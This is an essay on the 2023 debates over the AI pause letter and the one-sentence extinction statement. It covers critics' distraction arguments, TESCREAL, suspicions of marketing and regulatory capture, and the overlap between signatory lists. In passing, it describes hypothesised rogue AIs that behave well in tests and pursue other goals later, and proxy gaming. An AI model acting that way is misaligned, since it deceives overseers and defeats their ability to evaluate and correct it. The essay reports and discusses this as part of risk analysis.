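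Concerns about misuse and present harm lead to opposite policies on disclosure. Someone who fears that terrorists or propagandists will copy a model wants its details kept secret. Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to publish those details so that outsiders could see what went into the product. Giving a regulator confidential access might satisfy both sides, but a company that talks only about malicious users can easily justify showing its records to nobody.

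The law can also move responsibility onto customers. *GPAI Policy Brief*, an April 2023 paper on general-purpose AI, opposed letting developers escape responsibility with "a standard legal disclaimer". Otherwise, a developer could profit from a hospital's or an employer's use of its model and leave those customers responsible for whatever went wrong. The brief therefore called for rules covering the development stage as well as the finished application.

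The critics counted deliberate abuse among AI's harms. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a 2023 Scientific American article by Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, opens with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. The last is misuse by any ordinary definition, since people make it on purpose. Coldewey summarised the four researchers' position as a concern with harms "attributable to misuse of the tech today", though they had blamed the companies' own practices. The critics distrusted accounts in which outsiders misuse AI and the companies protect the public from them.

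Lazar and his co-authors were more willing to use misuse as an argument. They wrote that any harm a rogue AI might do was far more likely to be done first by a "rogue human" with an AI's help. They meant this as a reason to worry less about runaway machines, but someone who feared bioterrorism could have agreed with it. Some of the critics could therefore have shared a concern about misuse with such people, provided that the rogue humans could include executives and governments.

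### Does talk of extinction distract?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention, money or law-making away from present harms. Sarah Myers West was managing director of the AI Now Institute, a New York non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. In the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, she said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need". Mitchell called ignoring current harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that science-fiction worries had already "diverted resources" from pressing risks.

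The other side's standard answer was that nobody has to choose between short-term and long-term risks. Tegmark said people should take both seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the pause letter cited, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. When his centre published the extinction statement, he wrote on Twitter that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice was "yes/and", not "either/or". Brauner and Chan (2023) made a similar case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time that August. Chan was well placed to make it because he had also signed, with more than 250 others, a statement on AI harms and policy from FAccT, the main research conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

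Hendrycks's "yes/and" answers the accusation that worrying about extinction means not caring about discrimination. It is a weaker answer to the hypothesis that attention to one issue crowds out the other, because newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Hendrycks could sincerely want attention for both and still draw it away from one. Researchers later tested whether this happened, but in 2023 both sides were mostly guessing.

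Lazar and his co-authors argued for dealing with present harms first, asking why anyone should trust society to handle future AI "if we won't do the hard work" on the AI it already has. They also argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. If the signatories instead thought the danger would come only after some unpredictable scientific advance, then in their critics' view other risks were more urgent. This argument leaves out people who were unsure how soon the danger would come, for whom some preparation was reasonable whichever turned out to be true.

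The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* adopted the critics' position in June 2023. Besides calling such talk a distraction, the editors argued that the spectre of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which benefits technology companies, and lets a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told them that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

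The philosopher Huw Price, a founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered the editorial twice, first with Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) and then alone in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Criminal courts likewise place the heavier burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. With AI, Price argued, the terrible mistake would be wrongly dismissing the danger, so the heavier burden falls on those who want to dismiss it.

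His main example was the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on its booster rockets, warned that freezing weather made a launch too dangerous. NASA officials were "appalled" at the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

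Price took commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound". Scaling NASA's target down in proportion to the eight billion lives now at stake would have given a limit of roughly one in 100 trillion, which would forbid almost anything. He recognised the objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that a big enough imaginary disaster could justify any precaution. He thought it did not apply here because many leading AI scientists were giving probabilities that were far from tiny.

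Price makes a good case against the word "fearmongering". Nature's editors wrote as if they knew the danger was negligible, but they could not have known that. But his principle doesn't show how much money or parliamentary time the danger deserves, and he conceded that resources are finite and choices have to be made. He also left Kak's complaint largely unanswered, because a risk can be worth taking seriously even when a narrow group of people controls the discussion of it.

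Someone can also accept the existential threat and still put present risks first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommended that policymakers and researchers give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent risks while continuing to study the threat from more general systems. This differs from the critics' view mainly in how it treats the remaining time and energy.

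### Advertising and incumbents

Many critics suspected that the warnings were good for business. Kapoor and Narayanan used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's own boasts. The Future of Life Institute had cited OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", although success in exams designed for people is weak evidence of how useful a program is at work. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that repeating such claims helped the companies by presenting them as makers of "otherworldly tools".

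Critics were also suspicious of the regulation that AI executives proposed. According to The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all*, Sam Altman had suggested that the American government license those it trusted to train AI models. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, who had signed the pause letter, said licences "are a kinda moat", meaning they keep competitors out. Lazar and his co-authors compared the executives behind the extinction statement to people who want to sell fire and also run the fire brigade, and thought the rules they had proposed would "further cement their power".

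These two suspicions are harder to reconcile than critics often assumed. Nature's editors said that fear of powerful AI weakened the case for regulating the industry, while The Conversation warned of rushed regulation that would suit the biggest companies. Both could be true if the companies wanted licences but feared liability. In that case, however, the objection is to a particular kind of law, and the pause letter had asked for liability.

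The suspicion also fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. Heads of AI companies signed the statement, which asked nothing specific of them. The letter asked the leading laboratory to stop, which makes it an unlikely advertisement for that laboratory. Elon Musk's involvement complicates this, because he signed the letter, his foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and he had incorporated his own AI company that same month. Tegmark called it "quite hilarious" that people saw a plot to slow the competition, and said Musk had no part in the drafting. That may well be true, but Musk could still have gained from a pause.

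Neither Nature's editors nor Kapoor and Narayanan gave evidence that investors had responded to the warnings. A company that profits from a warning may also be right. Price wrote that good safety procedures try to filter out noise such as attacks on whistleblowers' motives, unless those motives affect the credibility of the advice. Motives obviously affect the credibility of company executives, but they matter much less for Dori-Hacohen or for the academics who signed the letter because they distrusted the same companies.

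### The charge of ideology

In their statement, the four *Stochastic Parrots* researchers also attacked the beliefs behind the letter. They called the Future of Life Institute "a longtermist organization", in a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced, and linked it to a future in which humans become "radically enhanced posthumans", settle space and create trillions of digital people. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. The researchers called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm.

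Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, developed this into a larger theory. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings;
- extropianism, which looks forward to settling space and to many kinds of posthuman mind;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon build a superhuman intelligence;
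- cosmism, a close relative of extropianism;
- rationalism, the community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym began as a way to save space. They and Gebru were drafting a paper in which individuals such as Nick Bostrom belonged to so many of these movements that listing them each time became unmanageable. Gebru's motives were partly professional. More than ten years earlier, someone had told her that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, but people with such views were then on the fringe of her field and she could avoid them. By 2023 they were funding its largest companies, and she felt they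 were "preventing me from doing my job".

Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper argues that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most things a human mind can) is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, according to DAIR's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out the steps in the argument. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the later movements grew out of it and share members with it, and some leading figures in them have praised writers known for scientific racism. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas then funded AGI research. Gebru and Torres treat the promise of utopia and the warning of apocalypse as two forms of the same belief, since both make AGI the most important thing in the world. They also argue that talk of existential risk lets companies call themselves "AI safety" organisations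 while selling unsafe products.

Ozy Brennan granted in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label helps outsiders notice shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, yet both expect AI to shape humanity's whole future. That doesn't mean they share an ideology, any more than a shared belief in elections means that Republicans and Democrats do. Brennan objected that Torres often wrote as if anyone who accepted one of the seven ideas accepted the rest.

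Brennan also thought the dispute was mostly about facts. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about it whether or not they care about trillions of unborn people, because they expect to be alive then. Brennan wrote that no significant number of them are acting on a one-in-a-billion chance. This answers the argument that Gebru had found ridiculous, but it doesn't show that she misheard it.

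Struckman and Kupiec's interviews support Brennan here, since few of those signatories were longtermist recruits. Ideology may help explain why the Future of Life Institute wrote what it did and who paid for the work, but it cannot explain why so many people with other worries signed.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers test a product against its intended use. A system intended for everything has no defined use, so nobody can design adequate tests for it, and this makes it unsafe today, whatever it becomes later. The pause letter's complaint that developers cannot control their own systems is fairly similar. AI safety advocates might have found more to agree with if Gebru and Torres had put this argument first, but calling those advocates heirs to eugenics made agreement unlikely.

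### The critics' later positions

Some critics responded by adopting the word "safety" themselves. In March 2024 a group of organisations wrote to the American standards agency that housed the new AI Safety Institute. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) explained that the group wanted the agency to keep "a broad view" of AI safety that covered every kind of algorithmic harm, and to stop speculative harms from overshadowing known ones.

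Bender and Hanna stayed closest to the 2023 position. In May 2025 they published *The AI Con*, a book against the industry's hype, in which they treat people who warn of AI catastrophe and people who sell AI as believers in the same myth. Narayanan and Kapoor changed their emphasis. By 2025 they were describing AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), and they insisted that this was "not to understate its impact". Arguments that relied on AI being weak have suffered as systems have become far more capable than GPT-4. The new position is easier to defend because electricity was powerful and people still controlled it. AI safety advocates dispute whether the comparison holds for systems that act on their own.

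AlgorithmWatch, a European group that works on present harms, moved slightly towards the other side in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It accepted that society should consider long-term risks but rejected AGI as the sole focus. It still thought longtermism and effective altruism received "outsized resources" because they suited Silicon Valley's ambitions.

The AI Now Institute became more interested in power and less in regulators. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, dismissed both "the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds" and debates about whether a single application is good or bad. It argued that people should ask instead whether OpenAI's unaccountable power was good for society. In 2023 Myers West had called for regulation and enforcement. Two years later, the article excerpted in the institute's *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*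 argued that policy levers would fail unless campaigners built "power from below" by showing people how AI affected their material lives.

That summer AI Now helped organise a public statement in response to President Trump's plan for AI. In the AI Now Institute's *Trump’s Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate*, Myers West discussed wages, the environment and community health, and said the public should have a voice in "whether and under what conditions" anyone uses the technology. The Future of Life Institute had made much the same demand in the letter she criticised, which said such decisions should not be left to unelected tech leaders.

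## How did one sentence unite people who disagreed about the danger?

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety asked for signatures on a much shorter text, its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories on the day of publication, 30 May 2023. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the pause letter.

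The centre wrote in a preamble that people were already discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI" but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. It wanted to open up that discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who privately fears AI may keep quiet because she expects colleagues to laugh, and a public list of names can show her that they won't. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their fears only in private.

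### What the centre left out

The sentence left out how AI might kill everyone, who would be to blame, when it might happen and what governments should do. Each of those subjects had caused trouble for the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March. The letter's talk of nonhuman minds upset the AI ethics critics, its remark about unelected tech leaders implied that the companies were to blame, and its proposed six-month pause left almost everyone dissatisfied, including many who signed.

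Hendrycks gave two reasons for keeping the statement short. He told Roose that the centre had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". According to Roose, he also hoped to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or remedies. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) quoted him as saying that with a longer text "people might object to small details".

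A long list of demands may dilute the message and confuse readers even if every signatory supports all of it, while a single unpopular demand can drive signatories away. Disagreement doesn't always stop people from signing, though. Moshe Vardi signed the pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line, but he and others then told interviewers what they thought was wrong with it. Signatories of the extinction statement had much less to disown because it was only one sentence long.

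### How two comparisons suggest different causes

A pandemic usually starts without anyone intending it and then spreads on its own, which is roughly how someone worried about misalignment imagines a runaway AI system. Nuclear war is closer to misuse, because nuclear weapons do nothing until people use them. Readers could therefore choose the comparison that fit the danger they already had in mind.

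Each comparison can also support the opposite reading. Terrorists might start a pandemic deliberately, and a nuclear war might begin by mistake. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) retells a near miss from the Cuban missile crisis. A Soviet submarine had lost radio contact while American warships dropped small depth charges around it, and its crew could not tell whether a world war had started. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. The danger came from frightened people with bad information.

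Present harm is much harder to read into the sentence, because a biased hiring program does not resemble a pandemic or a nuclear war. Some signatories still read it that way. Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told NPR about threats ranging from near-term effects on minorities to later catastrophes (Michigan Public, 2023). Most AI ethics critics did not share that reading. Because the sentence did not name a cause, people worried about misuse and people worried about misalignment could both sign it, but the word "extinction" still put off those who wanted to start with today's products.

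Some journalists added a cause for the danger. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) opened with the warning that AI models could soon be smarter than people, and that limits were needed so that they "don't take control over humans". The centre's sentence does not mention control, intelligence or limits. A reader of that report would have thought the signatories were warning about misalignment and endorsing limits to prevent it.

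### The dangers the centre described elsewhere

Hendrycks was willing to name causes when he had more space. In an email that CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* quoted, he gave three:

- malicious people could use AI to design biological weapons deadlier than any natural pandemic;
- malicious people could deliberately release a rogue AI that tried to harm humanity;
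- businesses could hand more and more of the economy to AI to stay competitive, until people depended on it too much to switch it off.

The first is misuse. The second combines misuse with a machine that no one can control, and the third is a structural risk that ends in loss of control. None of the three requires the classic misalignment story, in which well-meaning engineers build a system that pursues goals they did not intend. The director of the organisation behind the statement therefore attributed extinction mostly to human decisions, while some of the press focused on clever machines.

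Hendrycks was not entirely consistent about this. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as "immediate AI risks", then separately raised the possibility that future AIs might threaten human existence. This makes misuse sound like a current problem, distinct from the extinction risk posed by later systems. The release's headline was also blunter than the statement. The signatories had agreed that the risk belonged "alongside" nuclear war, but the headline described it as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

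The centre's website listed eight example risks that reporters could choose from. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) mentioned chemical weapons designed by AI, personalised disinformation, human dependence on machines, and synthetic minds that evolve beyond human control. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* also gave four examples, including weapons, misinformation and dependence, but its fourth was the concentration of AI in a few hands, which could let regimes impose narrow values through surveillance and censorship. None of the BBC's examples involves a machine with aims of its own, and most would have been familiar to the AI ethics critics.

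In June the Center for AI Safety published a much fuller account, the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. The centre's *AI Safety Newsletter #11* presented it as an answer to the question "why exactly is AI such a risk?" The paper sorts catastrophic risks into four categories by cause.

| Category | Type of cause | Example | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen | Stronger biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
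| AI race | Environmental or structural | Armies and companies give AI more control because they fear losing to rivals | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | A careless laboratory leaks a dangerous model | Audits, better information security, several layers of defence |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | A system behaves well in tests and pursues other goals once people depend on it | Research on control, no use in the riskiest settings, an international off-switch |

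Only the last category is misalignment in the ordinary sense. Hendrycks and colleagues called control a problem unique to AI, but wrote that this part of the paper would discuss "more speculative technical mechanisms" than the others.

The part on malicious use relies on more familiar facts. The paper cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and predicts that AI assistants could raise the number by orders of magnitude. It also describes the 2022 experiment that the Future of Life Institute had mentioned in its FAQ. Researchers changed a drug-discovery system to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Producing a candidate on a computer is a long way from making and releasing it, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily someone can redirect a useful system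 than of how many people an attacker could kill.

The paper treats present harms throughout as early or smaller versions of catastrophe. One of its examples of rogue behaviour is "proxy gaming", also called reward hacking. Hendrycks and his co-authors say it has already perpetuated bias, and cite a 2019 study of software that selected patients for extra medical care. They conclude that ignoring other risks while trying to prevent extinction makes no practical sense, because disinformation, concentrated power and automation could all grow into something irreversible.

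A week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety used its newsletter to support proposals from the AI Now Institute, one of the pause letter's critics. The center hoped to build "a broad coalition", and it agreed that developers should be liable for harm from their systems, whether copyright infringement or a chemical weapon, and that people should be able to override an AI's decisions.

The centre could therefore have written a longer statement that some AI ethics critics liked better, but it would probably have lost other signatories. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably not have signed a call for public control of general-purpose AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted companies to show that a system would be safe before they began training it, to employ at least 30 per cent of their research scientists on safety, and to avoid releasing the most powerful models openly.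 The list of 30 interventions that Hendrycks had imagined was close to what his centre published within a month, and almost every item would have required someone to give something up.

### Why company heads could sign

For OpenAI, signing the pause letter would have meant promising to halt its own work. Sam Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, but it did drop the pause. An executive could sign it and keep training the next model without breaking any promise.

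Altman wanted to regulate AI rather than halt it. In the week before the statement, he and two colleagues had proposed cooperation between the leading developers, more technical research and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He had also supported government licences for makers of the most advanced models, as Roose noted. On 22 June he told a conference in San Francisco that global regulation was a much better option than stopping AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says AI Could End Poverty*. The extinction statement was compatible with these positions because it did not mention remedies.

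The way the centre collected signatures may also have helped. It first showed the sentence to a few prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, and the text then reached several of the big laboratories. An executive who signed was joining Hinton and his own competitors, so he wasn't alone in telling customers that his product might be dangerous. That is a guess about motives, and the executives left little direct evidence. Lila Ibrahim, who signed as chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, said in an interview with Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be "just me guessing". Someone with that view has a reason to sign a sentence about mitigating a risk, but little reason to shut down a laboratory.

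### Marketing and regulatory capture

Because the executives gave up nothing, many observers wondered what they stood to gain, and some suspected that the warning was an advertisement. The Los Angeles Times repeated its columnist Brian Merchant's argument from March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for a man in Altman's position. The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning* called such a statement "something like a reverse marketing campaign", since it told people how powerful and new the products were. The newspaper still thought people should heed the warning because so many leading researchers had signed it.

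A second suspicion was regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the rules meant to restrain it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that the centre's funding was opaque and speculated that its campaign might be connected with the executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation and were then included when legislators wrote it. The centre did not immediately answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about its funding, but that is weak evidence on the day of a big announcement. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had better grounds for their similar charge, because Altman had publicly supported licences.

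Meta's leaders did not sign, as the centre's press release pointed out. If frightening people were good advertising for anyone who sold AI, Meta would have had as much reason to sign as its rivals. But licences and restricted access would have hurt Meta more than its rivals, because its LLaMA model was already circulating outside the company's control. Meta's absence therefore fits the theory about regulation slightly better than the theory about marketing. It also fits a much simpler explanation, that the company's chief AI scientist thought the warning was wrong.

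A company may also support regulation in general but oppose specific rules. Confino (2023), in *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’*, mentioned a report in Time that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's draft law. The extinction statement let executives avoid this kind of conflict because it proposed no remedy, so signing it didn't commit them to any bill.

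None of this shows that the executives were insincere. Their signatures are weak evidence either way, because signing required little sacrifice and a chief executive could have done it out of real fear or for good publicity. The charge of marketing also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell signed, such as Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that people might deal with "one of these challenges in timely fashion".

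### The objections of LeCun and Ng

Some of the statement's best-known opponents were AI researchers who thought the danger was imaginary. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but unlike them he did not sign. According to the BBC, he tweeted that AI researchers mostly reacted to such "prophecies of doom" by "face palming".

This was partly a claim about what researchers believed, and Hendrycks said the opposite, telling Roose that it was a "very common misconception", even among AI researchers, that there were only "a handful of doomers". The statement showed that there were more than a handful, since several hundred people had signed. It did not show which view was more common, because people who disagreed had nowhere to sign. LeCun's tweet was not based on a count either. He also worked for a company that strict rules on releasing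 models would hurt, so critics who dismissed Altman because of his employer should have been equally wary of LeCun.

Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning to a large online audience, was more puzzled than scornful. In a reply titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, he wrote that he really respected scientists who had signed, but he wanted "a real conversation about the realistic risks". His puzzlement was reasonable, because someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction needs to hear how it would happen, and the centre had deliberately left that out. The omission made the sentence easy to sign but useless for persuading sceptics, since it gave them only the names of people who were worried.

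The paper that the centre published later that month was the proper answer to Ng, because it described how each kind of catastrophe might unfold. Sceptics could now argue over specific claims, such as whether a chatbot really helps an amateur to make a pathogen. But the hundreds of people who had signed the sentence had not signed the paper, so the centre never had a detailed argument with a long list of names behind it.

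Some people accepted that there was some danger but thought extinction was the wrong place to start. Hendrycks replied that the two sets of concerns "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically". He told the BBC that dealing with some of today's issues would help with many of tomorrow's, and his June paper gave examples of such links. But if fixing present problems also reduces later ones, an AI ethics critic could reasonably ask why the centre had left the present problems out of its sentence.

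### Bruce Schneier's signature

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but on 1 June, two days after its publication, he wrote in a blog post titled *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, one "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He had believed he was signing a statement to that effect, and the headlines about extinction surprised him.

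His mistake was to concentrate on the comparison with other risks and pass over the word "extinction". At a security conference in April he had given a talk about humanity becoming too powerful for its systems of government, and had mentioned AI together with synthetic biology and nuclear weapons. When he read the centre's sentence, he put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket" and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". Most people think of a pandemic as something that humanity survives, so the comparison made the claim sound milder to him, while the word "extinction" made it sound much worse to the editors who wrote the headlines.

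Schneier also agreed with Lazar and colleagues that more urgent risks deserved more weight, and with their guess that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off. His agreement does not show that the other signatories thought so. He publicly admitted that he had misread the 22-word statement, and concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

Since a signature did not even guarantee belief in extinction, a government could learn little else from it. People could sign whether they put the chance at one in two or one in ten thousand, whether they supported a worldwide ban or licences, and whether they feared bioterrorists or superintelligence. The loose wording brought in more people but made it harder to know what any one of them meant. This mattered little for the centre's stated purpose of opening up discussion. A minister could fairly conclude that many eminent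 people thought AI belonged among the gravest risks, but would have to ask them for more detail before drafting a law.

The signatories of the extinction statement also agreed on less than Stix and Maas had recommended. With the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind, a legislator can at least see which measure has support, but the signatories left both the reasons and the measure open.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, signed the statement as head of the start-up Inflection AI. In September he called "the existential-risk stuff" a "completely bonkers distraction" and said there were "like 101 more practical issues", including privacy, bias and facial recognition. Yet in the same comments, reported by Confino, he wanted limits on AI systems that improve themselves without human oversight, and suggested that this might be a licensed activity, like handling anthrax or nuclear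 materials. His list of practical issues could have come from an AI ethics critic, while the licensing he suggested is a fairly strict precaution against misalignment. Anyone seeking his support for a bill would have needed to know both positions, which they could not have learned from his signature.

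## Do the signatory lists show two separate camps?

We can learn little about a person's beliefs from one signature, but comparing who signed which text is more useful. If AI safety advocates and AI ethics critics formed two solid camps, the safety advocates should have signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and the critics should have signed neither. The table sorts 18 well-known people by whether they appear on each text's list of signatories. For the pause letter, it uses the Future of Life Institute's list of 111 prominent signatories as of 5 May 2023. For the extinction statement, it uses the Center for AI Safety's list as of 31 May, the day after the statement came out.

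| | On the extinction statement | Not on the extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| **On the pause letter** | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Emad Mostaque | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Gary Marcus, Daron Acemoglu, Marc Rotenberg |
| **Not on the pause letter** | Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Bruce Schneier, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yann LeCun, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |

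Acemoglu is an economist at MIT, and Rotenberg is president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Hassabis runs Google DeepMind.

A missing name is weaker evidence than a listed one, because the institute's document leaves out more than 27,000 lesser-known signatories and the centre's page showed the end of its list only to visitors who clicked for more. But other sources support most of the absences. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton had not signed the pause letter. Meyer noticed that Musk and Wozniak were missing from the extinction statement, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted the same of LeCun. Bender responded to the statement on Twitter, saying that people should worry about the "real harms" that corporations were doing, not about Skynet, the computer in the Terminator films. The lists are the only evidence for the absences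 of Marcus, Acemoglu, Rotenberg and Schneier.

If there were only two camps, two of the four cells would be empty, but both contain names. A selection of famous names cannot show how common each combination was.

### What separates the four groups

The request for a pause explains why many people signed only the extinction statement. Altman thought the request was badly specified, while Yudkowsky thought it asked for far too little. Hinton told Reuters in early May that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023), although he also put himself "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk". All three could sign the extinction statement because it didn't mention a pause, even though they disagreed about almost everything to do with one.

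Employers also influenced who signed. Hinton still worked for Google in March, and Meyer wrote that Hinton had held back from criticising any company while he was there. His absence from the pause letter therefore has two good explanations, and the list doesn't show which mattered more.

Working at a leading laboratory did not stop everyone from signing the letter, however. Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, all researchers at DeepMind, signed both the letter and the later extinction statement, though Krakovna was not a typical employee because she had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Hassabis, who ran the company, signed only the statement. A chief executive who asks for a pause is announcing company policy, not just giving an opinion as a researcher would. Nobody from Meta had signed the extinction statement when it came out, but a later copy of the centre's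 list includes a research scientist at Meta AI and a director in the company's marketing division.

Academic discipline explains very little about who signed which document. Among economists, Acemoglu signed only the pause letter, while Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek signed the extinction statement. The centre's press release highlighted its nuclear scientists, yet Rachel Bronson, the president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, signed the pause letter and is not on the centre's list.

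The people who signed only the pause letter are the hardest to explain. Musk clearly believed that AI could cause extinction, so the natural explanation, that these people doubted the risk, does not fit him. In July, Fortune (2023) reported his warning that AI might "go Terminator" and his claim that he had founded xAI partly to prevent human extinction. Two of his xAI co-founders later signed the statement. Musk may not have been asked to sign, or may not have wanted to appear on a list headed by his competitors.

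LeCun, Gebru and Bender had even less in common. LeCun worked for one of the companies that Gebru and Bender blamed for the harms of AI, and he opposed the warnings because he thought they were wrong about the technology. Gebru and Bender agreed with him about that, but they wanted much stricter control of companies like his.

### What a signature can prove

Both organisations eventually had reasonable procedures for checking that signatories were real. The centre confirmed each one by email or through personal contact. The Future of Life Institute says it confirms every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each entry. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has also contacted the person directly or found a public declaration of support. These checks came too late to prevent LeCun from being named as a signatory of the pause letter,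 which he had to say on Twitter he did not support, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*.

A checked signature proves that someone publicly supported a text on a particular date, but not that they agreed with it, as the cases of Moshe Vardi and Schneier showed. The lists also changed over time. Bill Gates was not on the centre's list on 31 May but is on later copies, so his early absence meant only that he had not signed yet.

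Of the 111 prominent people in the institute's document, 39 were also on the centre's list on 31 May, and at least 44 are on the later copy. That is a large overlap for two texts with such different requests. It is partly because the two organisations knew many of the same people, and several of the 39 worked for the Future of Life Institute or had helped to found it.

The remaining 60 per cent or so are a mixed group, and so are the people who signed both. Nate Soares signed the pause letter and Yudkowsky refused to, though their fears were nearly identical. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* together.

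Four of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed about the pause letter also make an interesting comparison:

- Andrew Barto, who described misalignment, signed the extinction statement by 31 May.
- Benjamin Rosman, who feared misuse, had also signed by then.
- Alan Winfield, who was angry about the treatment of content moderators, is not on the centre's list.
- Vardi, who talked about lost jobs, polarisation and phishing, signed later.

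The first three fit the idea that people worried about misuse and misalignment could accept the sentence while people worried about present harm could not. Vardi doesn't fit it, and four people are far too few to show whether the idea is right.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen is the best single counterexample to the idea of two separate camps. The pause letter cited a paper that she and her co-author had presented at a conference on AI ethics. She complained to Reuters about the letter, but two months later she signed the extinction statement.

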